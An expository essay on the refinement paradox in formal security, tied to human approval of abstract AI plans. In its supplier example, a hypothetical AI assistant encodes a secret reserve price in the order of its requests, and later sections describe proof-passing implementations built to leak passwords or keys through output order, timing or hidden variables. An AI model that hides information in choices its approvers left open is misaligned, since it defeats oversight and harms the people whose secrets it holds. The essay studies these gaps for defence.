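# The refinement paradox and AI plans approved in the abstract

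## Specifications, plans and the choices they leave open

The refinement paradox is a result in computer security about turning a general description of a system into a working one. Even if the description protects a secret and the working system follows the description exactly, the system can leak the secret if the builder lets it influence decisions that the description left open. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) traces the observation to work by Jacob in 1989. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) acknowledges that "paradox" could be an overstatement, since refinement is meant to preserve what a specification describes, which need not include every property of the specification itself. Still, a person who approves an AI system's plan in outline and leaves the details to the system seems to be in much the same position as someone who approves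 the general description.

In a hypothetical example, a company is buying pumps and has set a reserve price, the most it is willing to pay, of €2,417,300. Its AI assistant knows this figure, which must be kept secret from the suppliers. Such secrecy is realistic, since the OECD's *Guidelines for Fighting Bid Rigging in Public Procurement* (2025) recommend that public buyers keep a similar figure, the reference price, on file and unpublished. The assistant proposes to "ask the eight shortlisted suppliers for quotes, one at a time, in any order", and a manager approves the plan. The assistant then writes to the suppliers in the order E, G, D, C, A, H, F, B. All eight requests have the same wording, and none mentions money.

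Nothing in that log looks wrong. But there are 8! = 40,320 ways to order eight suppliers, so the choice of order can carry log₂ 40,320 ≈ 15.3 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. That is enough to specify any multiple of €100 below €4,032,000.

The code in this example uses ordinary arithmetic. The price, counted in hundreds of euros, is 24,173. Dividing that by 7! = 5,040 gives a quotient of 4, so E, the fifth name in the alphabetical list, is written to first. Dividing the remainder, 4,013, by 6! = 720 gives a quotient of 5, so G, the sixth of the seven names left, is next. Continuing with 5!, 4! and so on gives D, C, A, H, F, B. Anyone who knows the rule and sees the order can reverse the arithmetic to recover the price, €2,417,300.

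The order of the requests can leak the reserve price only if someone outside the company sees it. A single supplier knows only when its own request arrived, but suppliers who compare times can reconstruct the whole sequence. (The OECD advises buyers to limit communication among bidders, out of concern about collusion.) Someone also has to be able to interpret the order, which takes an accomplice if the assistant uses the arithmetic code. A cruder leak needs no accomplice. Suppose the assistant, trying to save time, starts with the suppliers whose past quotes came closest to the reserve price. A supplier that knows its rivals' usual prices could then roughly estimate the reserve price from who was contacted first.

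### The plan as a set of runs

The manager approved a specification, which describes the behaviours a system may show and usually permits more than one. To compare a specification with a system built from it, computer scientists usually write down behaviour as traces, where a trace is the record of one complete run. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) models a trace as a sequence of states and a system as the set of traces it can produce.

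In the supplier example, a trace has to record the reserve price at the start as well as the order of the requests that followed, because otherwise no one could use the traces to check whether the order depends on the price. With 40,320 possible prices and 40,320 possible orders, the approved plan permits about 1.6 billion traces, one for each combination.

The order is an open choice, a decision that a specification or plan leaves to whoever implements it. The technical term, nondeterminism, misleadingly suggests randomness. A nondeterministic specification only leaves a point unsettled, and whatever settles it later may be perfectly predictable.

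For Clarkson and Schneider, a concrete description refines an abstract one if its traces are a subset of the abstract one's traces. A system that always writes to the suppliers in alphabetical order has 40,320 traces, one for each price, and so does a system that follows the arithmetic code. All of these traces are among the 1.6 billion that the approved plan allows, so both systems refine the plan, and neither is a better implementation by this test.

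In real cases, a plan and its implementation rarely use the same terms. The plan contains the event "ask supplier E", while the implementation contains an email with a subject line, sent at 09:07. To check inclusion, engineers map each detailed run to a run in the plan's terms, using what Clarkson and Schneider call an interpretation function, and compare the results. Under the obvious mapping, an email sent at 09:07 and the same email sent at 09:12 both count as "ask supplier E", but the supplier can tell them apart. Timing and phrasing are therefore also open choices, even if nobody thought of them when approving the plan. The figure of 15.3 bits counts only the possible orderings, so it understates what the assistant could convey.

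### Why engineers leave choices open

Engineers have good reasons not to settle every choice before a plan is approved. Often the person writing the specification doesn't care how a point is decided, or doesn't yet know enough to decide it, and the builder can settle it later on grounds such as cost, speed or an early delivery date. For example, a manager who insisted on going through suppliers in alphabetical order would delay the purchase for no benefit if supplier B were closed on Mondays.

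There are other choices that the designer does not make. In *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, a book on the mathematics of programs with several processes running at once, Lamport (2025) recommends assuming as little as necessary about a program's surroundings, such as the operating system. The description must then allow those surroundings to behave in many different ways.

Leaving things out also keeps a design short enough to think about. Lamport gives the example of Virtuoso, an operating system that controlled some instruments on the Rosetta comet probe. Its makers began the next version with an abstract mathematical design, and the head of the project credited the abstraction with a much cleaner architecture and code about a tenth the size of the previous version's. Lamport calls this result unusual, since designers normally describe only the critical parts of a system abstractly.

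Programmers use stepwise refinement to turn an abstract design into a program, making the description more concrete at each step until a computer can execute it. Naumann and Ngo (2019), in *Whither Specifications as Programs*, give a small example. The specification is to increase a number x by at least 2. The first refinement allows only adding 3 or adding 5, and the second allows only adding 3. Each set of traces is contained in the one before it, so the final program meets the original specification, and nobody has to compare the two directly. The supplier plan could be refined in the same way, from "any order" to "the four domestic suppliers first" to a particular list.

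Refinement is attractive because an engineer can prove something once, about a short description, and have it hold for the long program at the end of the chain. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a message queue. If the abstract design never lets the queue exceed its capacity, a program that refines the design won't either. Engineers have used this method to verify operating-system kernels, file systems and cloud hypervisors (software that runs many virtual machines on one physical computer). Sun and colleagues also treat it as well known that refinement does not by itself preserve security.

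When a choice is made also matters. A builder may fix it before the system runs, or the system may make it anew each time. *Formal approaches to information hiding* likens implementing a specification to choosing a scheduler, a component that decides what happens next wherever the specification allows more than one thing. If somebody draws up the list of suppliers before the company sets its reserve price, nobody can have chosen the order to reveal that price, but the assistant in the example already knows the price when it picks the order.

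### Requirements on one run and on all runs

Suppose the manager now writes down a requirement that the assistant contact each supplier exactly once. An auditor can check whether a run meets this requirement by reading that run's log alone. A requirement that someone can check on each run by itself is a trace property, and a system satisfies it when all of its traces do.

The manager will also insist that no message state the price. This is also a trace property, but of a narrower kind called safety properties, which require that a particular bad event never happen. Clarkson and Schneider adopt an earlier analysis in which the bad event must occur within finite time and nothing later can remedy it. An email containing the price fits well, since nobody can unsend it. The rule about contacting each supplier once is only partly a safety property. Asking B twice is a bad event in this sense,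 but never contacting B is not, because at any moment B might still be next. Requirements that something must eventually happen are called liveness properties.

The remaining requirement, which matters most to the company, is that suppliers learn nothing about the price from the order. The log shows the order E, G, D, C, A, H, F, B and a reserve price of €2,417,300, but we can't tell from it whether the run complied, because that depends on what the assistant would have done at other prices. If it would have used the same order at every price, the order reveals nothing. If it was using the arithmetic code, it would have started with A at any price below €504,000, so starting with E rules out all those prices.

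Clarkson and Schneider introduced the word hyperproperty for a requirement on the whole set of possible runs, which may depend on comparing runs with one another. Naumann and Ngo illustrate the idea with a book. Checking its sentences one at a time can establish that its spelling is correct, but not that it is suspenseful. Hyperproperties also occur outside security. For example, a limit on the mean response time over all runs of a system is a hyperproperty, because whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

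Lamport counts a program as correct if it satisfies its desired behavioral properties, which are conditions that an individual execution either meets or fails to meet. This definition is sensible for most engineering purposes, but it doesn't cover the requirement about the order. An assistant using the arithmetic code contacts each supplier once and never states the price, so it is correct with respect to those two requirements. A proof of only a few lines shows that any refinement keeps such requirements, though it may lose secrecy.

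### Noninterference

The standard way to make "tells the suppliers nothing" precise is noninterference, the requirement that what an observer sees does not depend on the secret. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined it for groups of users. One group does not interfere with another if its use of certain commands has no effect on what the other group can see. Goguen and Meseguer meant the approach to cover partly and even entirely manual systems, so the analysis would be the same if a human purchasing clerk replaced the assistant.

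The assistant is the planner, the system that fills in the details. The manager is the approver, the person who accepts the abstract plan, in which each step can be carried out in several ways. A completion is one fully detailed way of carrying out such a plan, and the planner chose the completion E, G, D, C, A, H, F, B. The suppliers, who see the resulting actions, are the observer. Noninterference limits what information about the planner's secret can reach the observer. It does not depend on the approver's satisfaction or the planner's motives, so the well-meaning assistant that starts with the likeliest suppliers violates the requirement just as the one with the secret code does.

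Naumann and Ngo set out two meanings of "does not depend" for cases with open choices. On the weaker reading, the same observations must be possible whatever the secret is. The approved plan passes, because any of the 40,320 orders may go with any price, so a supplier who knows only the plan learns nothing about the price from seeing one of them. The stricter reading, observational determinism, requires that runs that start alike to the observer stay alike. The approved plan fails this test because it permits different orders from the same visible starting point. The alphabetical assistant passes on both readings, and the coded one fails on both. A manager who checked the plan for secrecy on the weaker reading would therefore have been right to find nothing wrong with it, even though the coded assistant follows that plan and reveals the price.

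Either reading would be too strict for the purchase as a whole. If the company rejects a €2.5 million quote because it exceeds the reserve price, the bidder may learn something about that price, and no buyer can avoid this entirely. Sun and colleagues point out that many practical systems need some controlled release of information. The requirement in the example covers only the order of the requests, and the company has no reason to release information through that order.

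Some proposals for overseeing AI, such as the "open agency" model, would have people regularly decide on plans that AI systems draw up, much as the manager does here.

If a specification protects a secret, what else must be true for every implementation to protect it too? And if a person approves an abstract plan that an AI system will fill in later, what has that person approved?

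## Why refinement keeps safety properties and can lose secrecy

A trace property is the set P of all runs that meet a requirement. A system T satisfies it when T ⊆ P (every run in T is also in P), and a refinement of T is some set T′ ⊆ T. Every run in T′ is in T, and every run in T is in P, so T′ ⊆ P. This proof covers liveness properties as well as safety properties, and chains of refinements as well as single ones, because each refinement only removes runs.

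The proof works because the subset relation defines both what it is to satisfy a trace property and what it is to refine a system, as Mantel points out in *Preserving Information Flow Properties under Refinement* (2001). The subset relation is transitive, so a refined system satisfies every trace property that the original satisfies.

A hyperproperty H is the set of all whole systems that meet a requirement, and T satisfies it when T ∈ H. T′ ⊆ T no longer guarantees that T′ satisfies the requirement whenever T does, because H can contain T without containing T′. Similarly, if everyone on a jury is an adult, so is everyone in any smaller group of its members, but if half the jury are women, a smaller group may have none.

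### One secret bit and two suppliers

Shrink the pump purchase to two suppliers, A and B, and shrink the reserve price to a single secret bit, which is 0 if the price is below €2 million and 1 otherwise. Write a run as the bit followed by the order of the requests. The plan "ask both suppliers, in either order" permits four runs:

T = {0AB, 0BA, 1AB, 1BA}

Suppose an observer knows T and sees the order but not the bit. If the order is AB, the run could be 0AB or 1AB, so the observer can't tell whether the bit is 0 or 1. The same is true if the order is BA. The plan therefore satisfies the weaker reading of noninterference.

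Now remove two of the runs:

T′ = {0AB, 1BA}

This is a refinement, since T′ ⊆ T. Each remaining run still contacts both suppliers once and never states the price. But an observer who knows T′ can infer the bit from the order of contact, because AB means 0 and BA means 1. Both runs were in the original plan, where 0AB kept the bit secret only because 1AB was also possible.

This leak differs from one through timing or phrasing, which are details that the plan doesn't mention. In 1994, McLean noted in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* that implementation detail can open new channels, but that removing possible outputs can also let a zero-capacity channel carry information. Here the capacity rises from zero to one bit without any added detail.

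Only three of the nine possible refinements of the small plan keep the secret. There are nine because an assistant that can handle either value of the bit has three options for each value (A first, B first, or either). The three safe systems always start with A, always start with B, or allow either order whatever the bit. Two others reveal the bit every time, and the remaining four reveal it in some runs. For example, if an assistant starts with A when the bit is 0 and uses either order when it is 1, starting with B reveals that the bit is 1. With eight suppliers and 40,320 prices, there are 40,320 to the power of 40,320 ways to assign one order to each price, and only 40,320 of them use the same order for every price. These counts don't show how likely a real assistant is to leak, since most of those assignments are absurd, but the subset test accepts all of them.

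Clarkson and Schneider use an even simpler example, a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit h. If we write the secret first and the output second, its runs are 00, 01, 10 and 11. The option of outputting h adds no runs, because h is always 0 or 1. So this system has the same runs as one that outputs 0 or 1 without reference to the secret, even though its description includes leaking h as an option. A system that always outputs h has only the runs 00 and 11, so it refines both.

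Refinement can also lose secrecy when systems are represented as more than plain sets of runs. Ryan (2001), in *Mathematical Models of Computer Security*, gives a similar counterexample in CSP, a notation for communicating processes. After a secret event, h1 or h2, the system may perform either of two public events, l1 or l2. In the leaking refinement, h1 always leads to l1 and h2 to l2. This version also satisfies a stricter kind of CSP refinement, which additionally limits the events a system may refuse.

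A refinement can also leak a secret without a coded message. In Mantel's example, a system has two public events and one secret event, each of which can happen at most once, in any order. A designer then requires one of the public events to wait until at least one of the other two events has happened. An observer who sees that public event before the other public one now knows that the secret event has occurred, even though the designer's change looks like a routine decision about sequencing.

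### Two definitions of secrecy

The weaker reading of noninterference has a standard formal version, generalized noninterference, which McLean credits to Daryl McCullough. For a run t, let high(t) be the secret inputs and low(t) everything the observer sees. In the form that Clarkson and Schneider take from McLean, a system T satisfies generalized noninterference when

∀ t₁, t₂ ∈ T  ∃ t₃ ∈ T :  high(t₃) = high(t₁)  and  low(t₃) = low(t₂)

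For any two runs t₁ and t₂ of the system, there must be a third that combines the secret inputs of t₁ with the visible events of t₂. In the four-run plan, if t₁ is 0AB and t₂ is 1BA, the required third run is 0BA, which the plan includes. T′ lacks 0BA, so it fails the condition.

The stricter reading was observational determinism. Write t[0] for the starting state of a run, ~ for "looks the same to the observer" when comparing states, and ≈ for the same relation between whole runs. A system satisfies observational determinism when

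∀ t, t′ ∈ T :  t[0] ~ t′[0]  ⇒  t ≈ t′

The four-run plan fails this, since 0AB and 0BA start alike and then diverge. An assistant that always starts with A passes.

| System | Runs | Generalized noninterference | Observational determinism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either order | 0AB, 0BA, 1AB, 1BA | holds | fails |
| Always A first | 0AB, 1AB | holds | holds |
| A first if 0, B first if 1 | 0AB, 1BA | fails | fails |
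| A first if 0, either order if 1 | 0AB, 1AB, 1BA | fails | fails |

The relevant difference between the formulas is the ∃ in generalized noninterference, which requires certain runs to exist. A refinement may delete those runs. Observational determinism only requires every pair of runs to pass a comparison. If a system satisfies it, the pairs that remain after a refinement have already passed, so the refined system satisfies it too.

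Observational determinism survives refinement, but it can still miss leaks. In the version that Clarkson and Schneider use, two runs count as alike if they differ only in that one stops earlier. An assistant that writes to A and then halts if the bit is 0, but goes on to write to B if it is 1, would pass, even though B learns the bit from receiving a request.

### The exact boundary

Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty subset-closed if removing runs from a system that satisfies it always leaves a system that satisfies it. They show that refinement preserves exactly these hyperproperties, at least when both systems use the same terms, a result they call "perhaps unsurprising". If T is a system's set of runs, its refinements are the subsets of T. Refinement therefore preserves a hyperproperty H exactly when every subset of every T in H is also in H, which is the definition of subset-closed.

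It is still useful because it replaces a question about every possible implementation with a question about the requirement alone, which someone can answer before anything is built.

Refinement preserves every trace property. As a hyperproperty, a trace property P is the set of all systems T ⊆ P, and any subset of T is also a subset of P. Refinement also preserves observational determinism, which isn't a trace property because it can't be checked one run at a time. So McLean was right to separate two claims. A requirement that refinement can destroy isn't a trace property, but it's false that refinement can destroy every requirement that isn't a trace property.

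Refinement also preserves a larger family of requirements called safety hyperproperties, which generalize safety properties. An ordinary safety property rules out a bad event that shows up in a single run. For a safety hyperproperty, the bad thing is a finite set of partial runs. Any system that violates the requirement can produce some such set M, and every system that can produce M violates the requirement. For observational determinism, M is a pair of partial runs that look alike to the observer at the start and then differ.

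In another example, a system stores a secret in k pieces, all of which are needed to reconstruct it. The system's runs, taken together, must not output all k pieces. A set of k runs that each output a different piece is enough to establish a violation, even if no single run reveals the whole secret.

Clarkson and Schneider's first theorem states that all safety hyperproperties are subset-closed. To see why, suppose that T satisfies one of them and that some refinement T′ does not. Then T′ can produce a set M of partial runs that is enough to violate the requirement. Every run of T′ is also a run of T, so T can produce M too. T therefore violates the requirement, which contradicts the assumption.

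Every safety hyperproperty is subset-closed, but the converse is false. For example, "every supplier must eventually get a request" is subset-closed because it is a trace property, but it is a liveness requirement, so it isn't a safety hyperproperty.

Generalized noninterference belongs to a different family, the possibilistic policies, which concern what the observer considers possible, regardless of how probable it is. They typically require every observation to be consistent with many secret behaviours. Clarkson and Schneider represent such a policy by a closure operator, a rule that takes a system's runs and adds the others it must have. In our example, the rule takes 0AB and 1BA and adds 0BA and 1AB.

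Their third theorem shows that these policies are all liveness hyperproperties, meaning any finite set of partial runs could come from a system that complies, because the missing runs can always be added. The only requirement that is both a safety and a liveness hyperproperty is the trivial one that every system meets. So no possibilistic secrecy policy that rules out any system can be a safety hyperproperty.

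This difference matters in practice to an auditor who can restart the assistant and watch it again. Suppose the auditor sees 0AB and then 1BA. These two runs prove that the assistant violates observational determinism, but they are inconclusive for generalized noninterference because the next run might be 0BA. After a thousand runs without a 0BA, the auditor would be suspicious, but only on the basis of probabilities, which are not part of a possibilistic policy.

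Refinement can destroy every possibilistic policy that rules out at least one system. The system that contains every conceivable run satisfies any closure rule, because there are no runs left to add. Every other system is a subset of it, so if the policy were subset-closed, every system would satisfy it. This argument is needed because refinement still preserves some policies that aren't safety hyperproperties, as in the example of the supplier who must eventually get a request.

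McLean's 1994 proof starts from the same system, which allows all runs. Suppose a policy requires any legal public behaviour to be possible alongside any secret behaviour. The full system satisfies this policy, but the subset of runs that copy the secret input to the public output violates it. If the policy were a trace property, some set P would contain all the runs of the full system but not all the runs of the subset, which is impossible.

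### Losses other than secrecy

The boundary result also applies to properties other than secrecy. Suppose a company requires that a system's mean response time, taken over all its runs, be at most one second. One design has two possible runs, which take 0.2 and 1.6 seconds, so the mean is 0.9 seconds. An implementer who drops the faster run has refined the design, but the mean is now 1.6 seconds. The refined system violates the requirement, even though the approved design allowed its one remaining run.

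Engineers can get around this for response times. Clarkson and Schneider observe that a limit on the longest response in each run is a trace property, which refinement preserves. McLean reports that Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport had suggested another substitute, the average over a long sequence of events within one run. McLean could find no comparably simple substitute for secrecy. One candidate used Kolmogorov complexity, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it, to define a run as secure if knowing its public events doesn't help anyone work out its secret input. McLean judged that this definition would sacrifice the simplicity that makes possibilistic policies attractive.

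Refinement can just as easily break a guarantee that something might happen. Suppose a council has one flat to let and a rule to give it to any eligible applicant. Twelve people apply, and the council promises that any of them might be chosen. A clerk who always picks the first name in the alphabet follows the rule every time, and each decision looks proper by itself, but the other eleven applicants never had a chance. The promise was that each applicant would get the flat in at least one possible run, and the clerk's habit removes eleven of those runs.

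If the rule had required drawing lots with equal chances, instead of letting the clerk pick "any applicant", the clerk's habit would have broken it. McIver and Morgan's 2003 chapter, *A probabilistic approach to information hiding*, uses a model of programs that distinguishes open choices from random ones. An implementer can refine the open choice "0 or 1" to "always 1", but a fair coin toss has no refinement except itself.

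One of McLean's examples, which is close to the supplier case, is a system that takes a set of integers and returns them in some order. Confidentiality may require that secret input not affect the order a public user sees. Integrity may require the reverse, that public input not affect the order a privileged user sees. Availability may require that public users be unable to delay privileged ones. McLean's argument applies to all three, because each requires that the system could have behaved differently, and a refinement can remove that possibility.

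### Where the result came from

Goguen and Meseguer's original 1982 version of noninterference didn't have this problem. As Clarkson and Schneider describe it, it applies only to deterministic machines, on which a given series of commands always has the same outcome, so an implementer has no open choices to settle. The problem arose when researchers extended noninterference to systems with open choices.

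McLean credits McCullough with noticing that refinement does not preserve many confidentiality properties. Jeremy Jacob studied the problem in work from 1988 and 1989, and Mantel uses the same notion of refinement as Jacob's 1989 paper, *On the Derivation of Secure Components*. Graham-Cumming and Sanders (1991) begin their abstract by stating that functional refinement is known not to preserve security. In 1994, McLean explained that this happens because these policies are properties of sets of runs rather than of individual runs. McLean thanks James Gray for first pointing out that they are not trace properties. Clarkson and Schneider later built the general theory of such properties.

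Jacob concluded that nobody can show that a system is secure outright, only that it is at least as secure as another. Ryan describes the comparison, which lists, for each thing the observer might see, all the runs of the system that fit it. The longer the list, the less the observer knows. In the four-run plan, the order AB fits two runs. It still fits two if the assistant always starts with A, but only one if the assistant follows the bit. Refinement only removes runs, so it can never lengthen these lists, and the most an implementer can do for secrecy by this measure is avoid shortening them.

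Ryan says the approach failed to catch on, presumably because people want to call a system either secure or insecure. Ryan finds this objection weak, since we rate safes by how long they withstand known forms of attack and nobody expects a safe to be simply "secure".

The name's origin is harder to trace than the result's, but the name was in use by 2001, when Ryan wrote of "what is sometimes referred to as the refinement paradox". Two years later, McIver and Morgan put the name in quotation marks and added a footnote saying that the result is not a paradox.

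### Is it a paradox?

McIver and Morgan explain that refinement preserves some properties and not others. The usual kind of refinement doesn't preserve speed either, and nobody finds that paradoxical. Jaeger and Hardin make a related point in *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems*, which also contains several programs built to leak in this way. They say that refinement compares systems by their results, whereas confidentiality limits how a system may reach a result.

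This is surely right as logic, since the four-run example contains no contradiction. But much of refinement's appeal is that one early proof is enough, and for secrecy it isn't. According to Mantel, developers must either prove secrecy again after every step, which takes a lot of work, or leave it until the end, when blocking the leaks may make the finished system useless. Morgan (2009) asks designers of new mathematical models of programs to be clear about the criteria for their refinement orders, and builds one with secrecy in mind. If refinement preserves only what its designers chose to preserve, the word "paradox" mostly reflects people's disappointed expectation that it would preserve secrecy too.

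McIver and Morgan quote Bill Roscoe as writing that it would take "a high order of sophistry" to call a process secure if it is allowed to behave as though it were insecure. By that standard, the plan to ask the suppliers in any order never protected the price, and the definition of secrecy used to approve it was wrong. This conflicts with Jaeger and Hardin's explanation that the plan had a property that refinement was never meant to preserve.

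McIver and Morgan's own measure of leakage supports Roscoe here. It is the largest drop in uncertainty about the secret that any way of settling the open choices could cause. For a program that may set a public variable to any value, the leakage is the logarithm of the number of secrets or of the number of public values, whichever is smaller. This gives one bit for the two-supplier plan and 15.3 bits for the eight-supplier plan. By this standard, the plan was already insecure when the manager approved it, and the assistant that used the arithmetic code merely took advantage of that.

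Roscoe's remedy, which requires the observer's view of the system to be deterministic, also rejects some secure systems. Ryan's example is a stream cipher, a device that encrypts a message by combining it with an unpredictable stream of bits. The encrypted output varies even when everything the observer can see starts out the same, so the observer's view isn't deterministic. Yet a good cipher in a well-designed system is secure, because the sender can neither influence nor predict the stream. The secrecy depends on this unpredictability, so a refinement that made the stream predictable would destroy it.

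Similarly, Clarkson and Schneider argue that it is reasonable to let a scheduler's public behavior be unpredictable if secret information can't influence the scheduler.

The cipher also has a weakness that Ryan credits to Johnson and Wittbold. A disloyal sender who can see each bit of the stream before submitting a message bit can transmit anything in the clear, without tampering with the stream. The cipher outputs 1 when the message bit and the stream bit differ, and 0 when they match. If the next stream bit is 1 and the sender wants an outsider to see a 1, the sender submits a 0. The system is therefore secure only while the sender doesn't know the open choices in time to use them.

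A list of permitted runs cannot capture this difference, because it doesn't record who settles an open choice or what that party knows. The same four runs describe an assistant who chooses the order based on the secret bit, a clerk who knows nothing about it, and a coin toss. Roscoe's verdict fits the assistant, who knows the secret and can settle the order, but it is too strict for the clerk and the coin toss.

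Another case, which Ryan takes from Gavin Lowe, shows how a description can permit a leak its author did not intend. Two unconnected processes run side by side. One may perform a secret event, and the other chooses between two public events. The author specified a single public choice, independent of the secret event, but it appears twice in a diagram of the combined system's states, once before the secret event and once after it. An implementer who works from the diagram may resolve the two copies differently, and then the public event reveals whether the secret event has occurred.

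Lowe (2004) found that most earlier definitions were either too weak, missing some sources of information flow, or too strong, rejecting systems that seem secure. Lowe also repeats Roscoe's distinction between a spy, an outsider trying to learn about an unsuspecting insider, and a mole, an insider trying to get information out. The approved supplier plan protects against a spy who knows only the plan and sees only the order, but not against a mole who chooses the order. The assistant that starts with the likeliest suppliers to save time also leaks information through the order, although it is neither a spy nor a mole.

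## Implementations constructed to leak while meeting their specification

The programmer who builds the system could also be a mole. In *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems*, Jaeger and Hardin imagine a malicious developer who delivers a program with a hidden trap and a machine-checked proof that the program meets its specification. Their examples use B, a method for refining specifications into programs by proved steps, and Coq, a tool for writing and checking proofs. Such proofs have commercial value because the Common Criteria, a standard for evaluating secure products, require formal methods at the highest levels of assurance.

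A single leaking program that passes every required proof refutes the idea that these proofs guarantee secrecy. But the examples are invented, so they don't show how often anyone builds such a program. Jaeger and Hardin also kept them simple, and a careful reviewer would probably notice most of them. They warn that real Trojan horses (programs with a hidden harmful function) are harder to detect, but they don't test this.

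### The login manager

The login manager stores a set of accounts, a password for each account, and the name of whoever is logged in. The passwords are secret, and in the specification only the log-in operation depends on them. Another operation gives any logged-in user a list of the accounts. The specification requires this list to contain every account exactly once, but allows any order.

The malicious version compares the password of the main account, root, with a guess, which is a number the developer can change. The program returns the accounts in ascending order if the password is below the guess, and in descending order otherwise. Both orders meet the specification, whatever the password is.

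Suppose root's password can be any of the 2²⁰ numbers from 0 to 1,048,575, and is 700,000. The developer sets the guess to 524,288 and asks for the list. It comes back reversed, so the password is at least 524,288. With a guess of 786,432, the list is ascending, so the password is below that. With 655,360, it is reversed again. These three calls leave 131,072 possible passwords, an eighth of the original number. Each call halves the number remaining, so 20 calls identify the password.

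Guessing passwords at the log-in prompt would take about half a million attempts on average. Many systems would lock the account long before that, but few would stop someone from listing the accounts 20 times.

The trick needs at least two accounts, since a list of one name is the same in both directions. With ten accounts, the developer could learn the whole password in a single call, without the guesses, by using an arithmetic code like the one in the supplier example. This works because ten names have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, more than the number of passwords.

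Jaeger and Hardin point out that keeping the passwords in private memory, guarded by a trusted operating system, wouldn't help, because the login manager has to read them to do its job. To protect them, someone has to check what the program's outputs depend on.

The leak can also be probabilistic. Lowe (2004) observes in *Semantic models for information flow* that information flows if an implementer settles two open choices at random but with different probabilities. Suppose the login manager returned an ascending list 60% of the time when the password was below the guess, and 40% of the time otherwise. Each call would carry at most about 0.03 bits, so the developer would need roughly 700 calls instead of 20. But this version would satisfy generalized noninterference, because both orders remain possible for every password.

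### A private key in a series of yes-or-no answers

Jaeger and Hardin's simplest example has a single operation, which may return either true or false. An honest programmer might make it always return true, or always false. The malicious version adds a variable that starts equal to a private key. Each call returns true if the variable is even and false if it is odd, then halves the variable, rounding down.

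The answers are the binary digits of the key, starting with the last, with false for 1 and true for 0. If the key were 11, which is 1011 in binary, the first four answers would be false, false, true, false. A 2,048-bit key would take 2,048 calls. The specification doesn't mention a key or any other stored data, but refinement in B lets a programmer add variables.

Coq has no built-in notion of refinement, but a developer can get a similar effect by changing how the program represents data. In Jaeger and Hardin's example, the specification describes two truth values, a test for whether two values are equal, and an unspecified function that takes a truth value and returns one. The malicious developer represents truth values as whole numbers, where even numbers mean false and odd numbers mean true, so 0 and 2 are equal by the specification's test. But the developer's function returns false for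 0 and true for 2, so the choice between 0 and 2 can carry hidden information that changes the result.

### Two attempts to repair the login manager

The specification could require the accounts to appear in ascending order. The list would then be the same for every password, so its order could reveal nothing. Jaeger and Hardin consider this impractical as a general method, partly because B has no way to state that a specification determines every output, and no algorithm can check this in every case. A later step can also introduce new choices. A specification that returns a set of accounts determines its output completely, but a programmer who then stores the set as a list can put the accounts in any order.

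Their other repair restricts what the list may depend on. The specification introduces a fixed function from sets of accounts to lists, and the operation must return this function's output for the current accounts. The developer can still choose any ordering rule, but changing a password can't change the list, because the rule's only input is the set of accounts, which is not secret from the user who requested the list.

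Even so, Jaeger and Hardin construct another valid refinement that leaks. The program first puts an encoded copy of root's password in the output variable. It then waits 10 units of time if the password is below the guess, and 20 units if it isn't. Finally, it replaces the encoded copy with the required list.

The final list is always correct, but someone who times the calls can run the same search as before, using short and long waits in place of ascending and reversed lists. Twenty calls are still enough. Someone who can read the output variable before it holds the final list doesn't need to time the calls.

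The repair fails because it controls only the result of the operation. Refinement in B ignores how long an operation takes and what its variables contain while it runs. Compilers can also introduce timing leaks unintentionally. Jaeger and Hardin recommend adding other methods for secrecy, such as noninterference and standard code analysis. They warn that a monitor, a small trusted component that filters every request for data, can contain the same kind of leak if it is poorly specified.

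### Leaks that exploit other gaps

Jaeger and Hardin use the name "refinement paradox" for most of their examples. It seems better to use it more narrowly, because the examples involve different gaps and need different repairs. The original login manager and the true-or-false operation fit the narrower sense, because in each the implementer uses a secret to settle a choice that the specification left open.

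A partial specification, by contrast, doesn't cover some situations. Jaeger and Hardin describe an operation that returns a file's contents to users with permission to read it and a blank value to everyone else, provided that the file exists. The specification doesn't cover requests for missing files. When the malicious version gets such a request, it creates a file that contains a secret and that only a user invented by the developer may read. It also leaves the new file out of the system's file count, which makes the file almost invisible. Programmers who call the operation from other B code must prove that the file exists, but people who use the finished program from outside don't have to.

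A Coq function that returns the first item of a list can have the same gap. One specification requires the caller to supply a proof that the list isn't empty, and another allows empty lists but doesn't restrict what the function returns for them. A developer can implement either specification with the same program, which returns a secret when the list is empty. Coq removes proofs when it produces the executable, so the first specification's safeguard disappears.

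We could treat a partial specification as an open choice that allows anything to happen if the file is missing. But a single run is enough to reveal the fault in the file reader, because reading shouldn't create files. A manager could therefore forbid file creation during reads with a trace property, which any refinement would preserve. Jaeger and Hardin advise covering every case in the specification, so that a request for a missing file has no effect.

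Their airlock example covers every case. Its two doors must never be open at the same time, and the operation that opens door 1 first checks that door 2 is locked. The malicious version makes this check and opens door 1. Then, if a condition chosen by the developer holds, it opens door 2, waits, and locks it again before the operation ends. The proof still succeeds because B requires the rule to hold before and after each operation, but not during it.

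The airlock involves no secret, and "never both open" is a safety property, which refinement should preserve. It does so for the states that B compares, but a record of every moment would show both doors open. The airlock therefore exploits an unmodelled observation, something people can observe in the real system but the description doesn't record. The delays in the repaired login manager are another example.

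Some authors also use the name of the paradox for these cases. *A Formal Development Cycle for Security Engineering in Isabelle* (2020) applies it to a message sent between two computers over a secure channel, when other programs on either computer can read the unencrypted text. The leak arises because the description omits those programs, and it doesn't require anyone to choose between permitted results.

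A model can also leave out requests that users can make. Jaeger and Hardin cite a flaw in PKCS#11, a programming interface for devices that hold cryptographic keys. The devices are never supposed to reveal a key to the user, but they can export one in encrypted form for use on another device, and they can decrypt messages. If a model treats encrypted keys and encrypted messages as different types of data, one can prove that no series of requests reveals a key. Real devices couldn't distinguish the two, so a user could export a key, have the device decrypt it as a message, and receive the key in readable form.

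### A contest for leaking programs

The Underhanded C Contest asks programmers to write innocent-looking code that misbehaves. In 2008 the task was to black out part of an image in a way that let someone recover it later. *2008 Winners* (Craver, 2009) reports that the contest drew over 100 entries.

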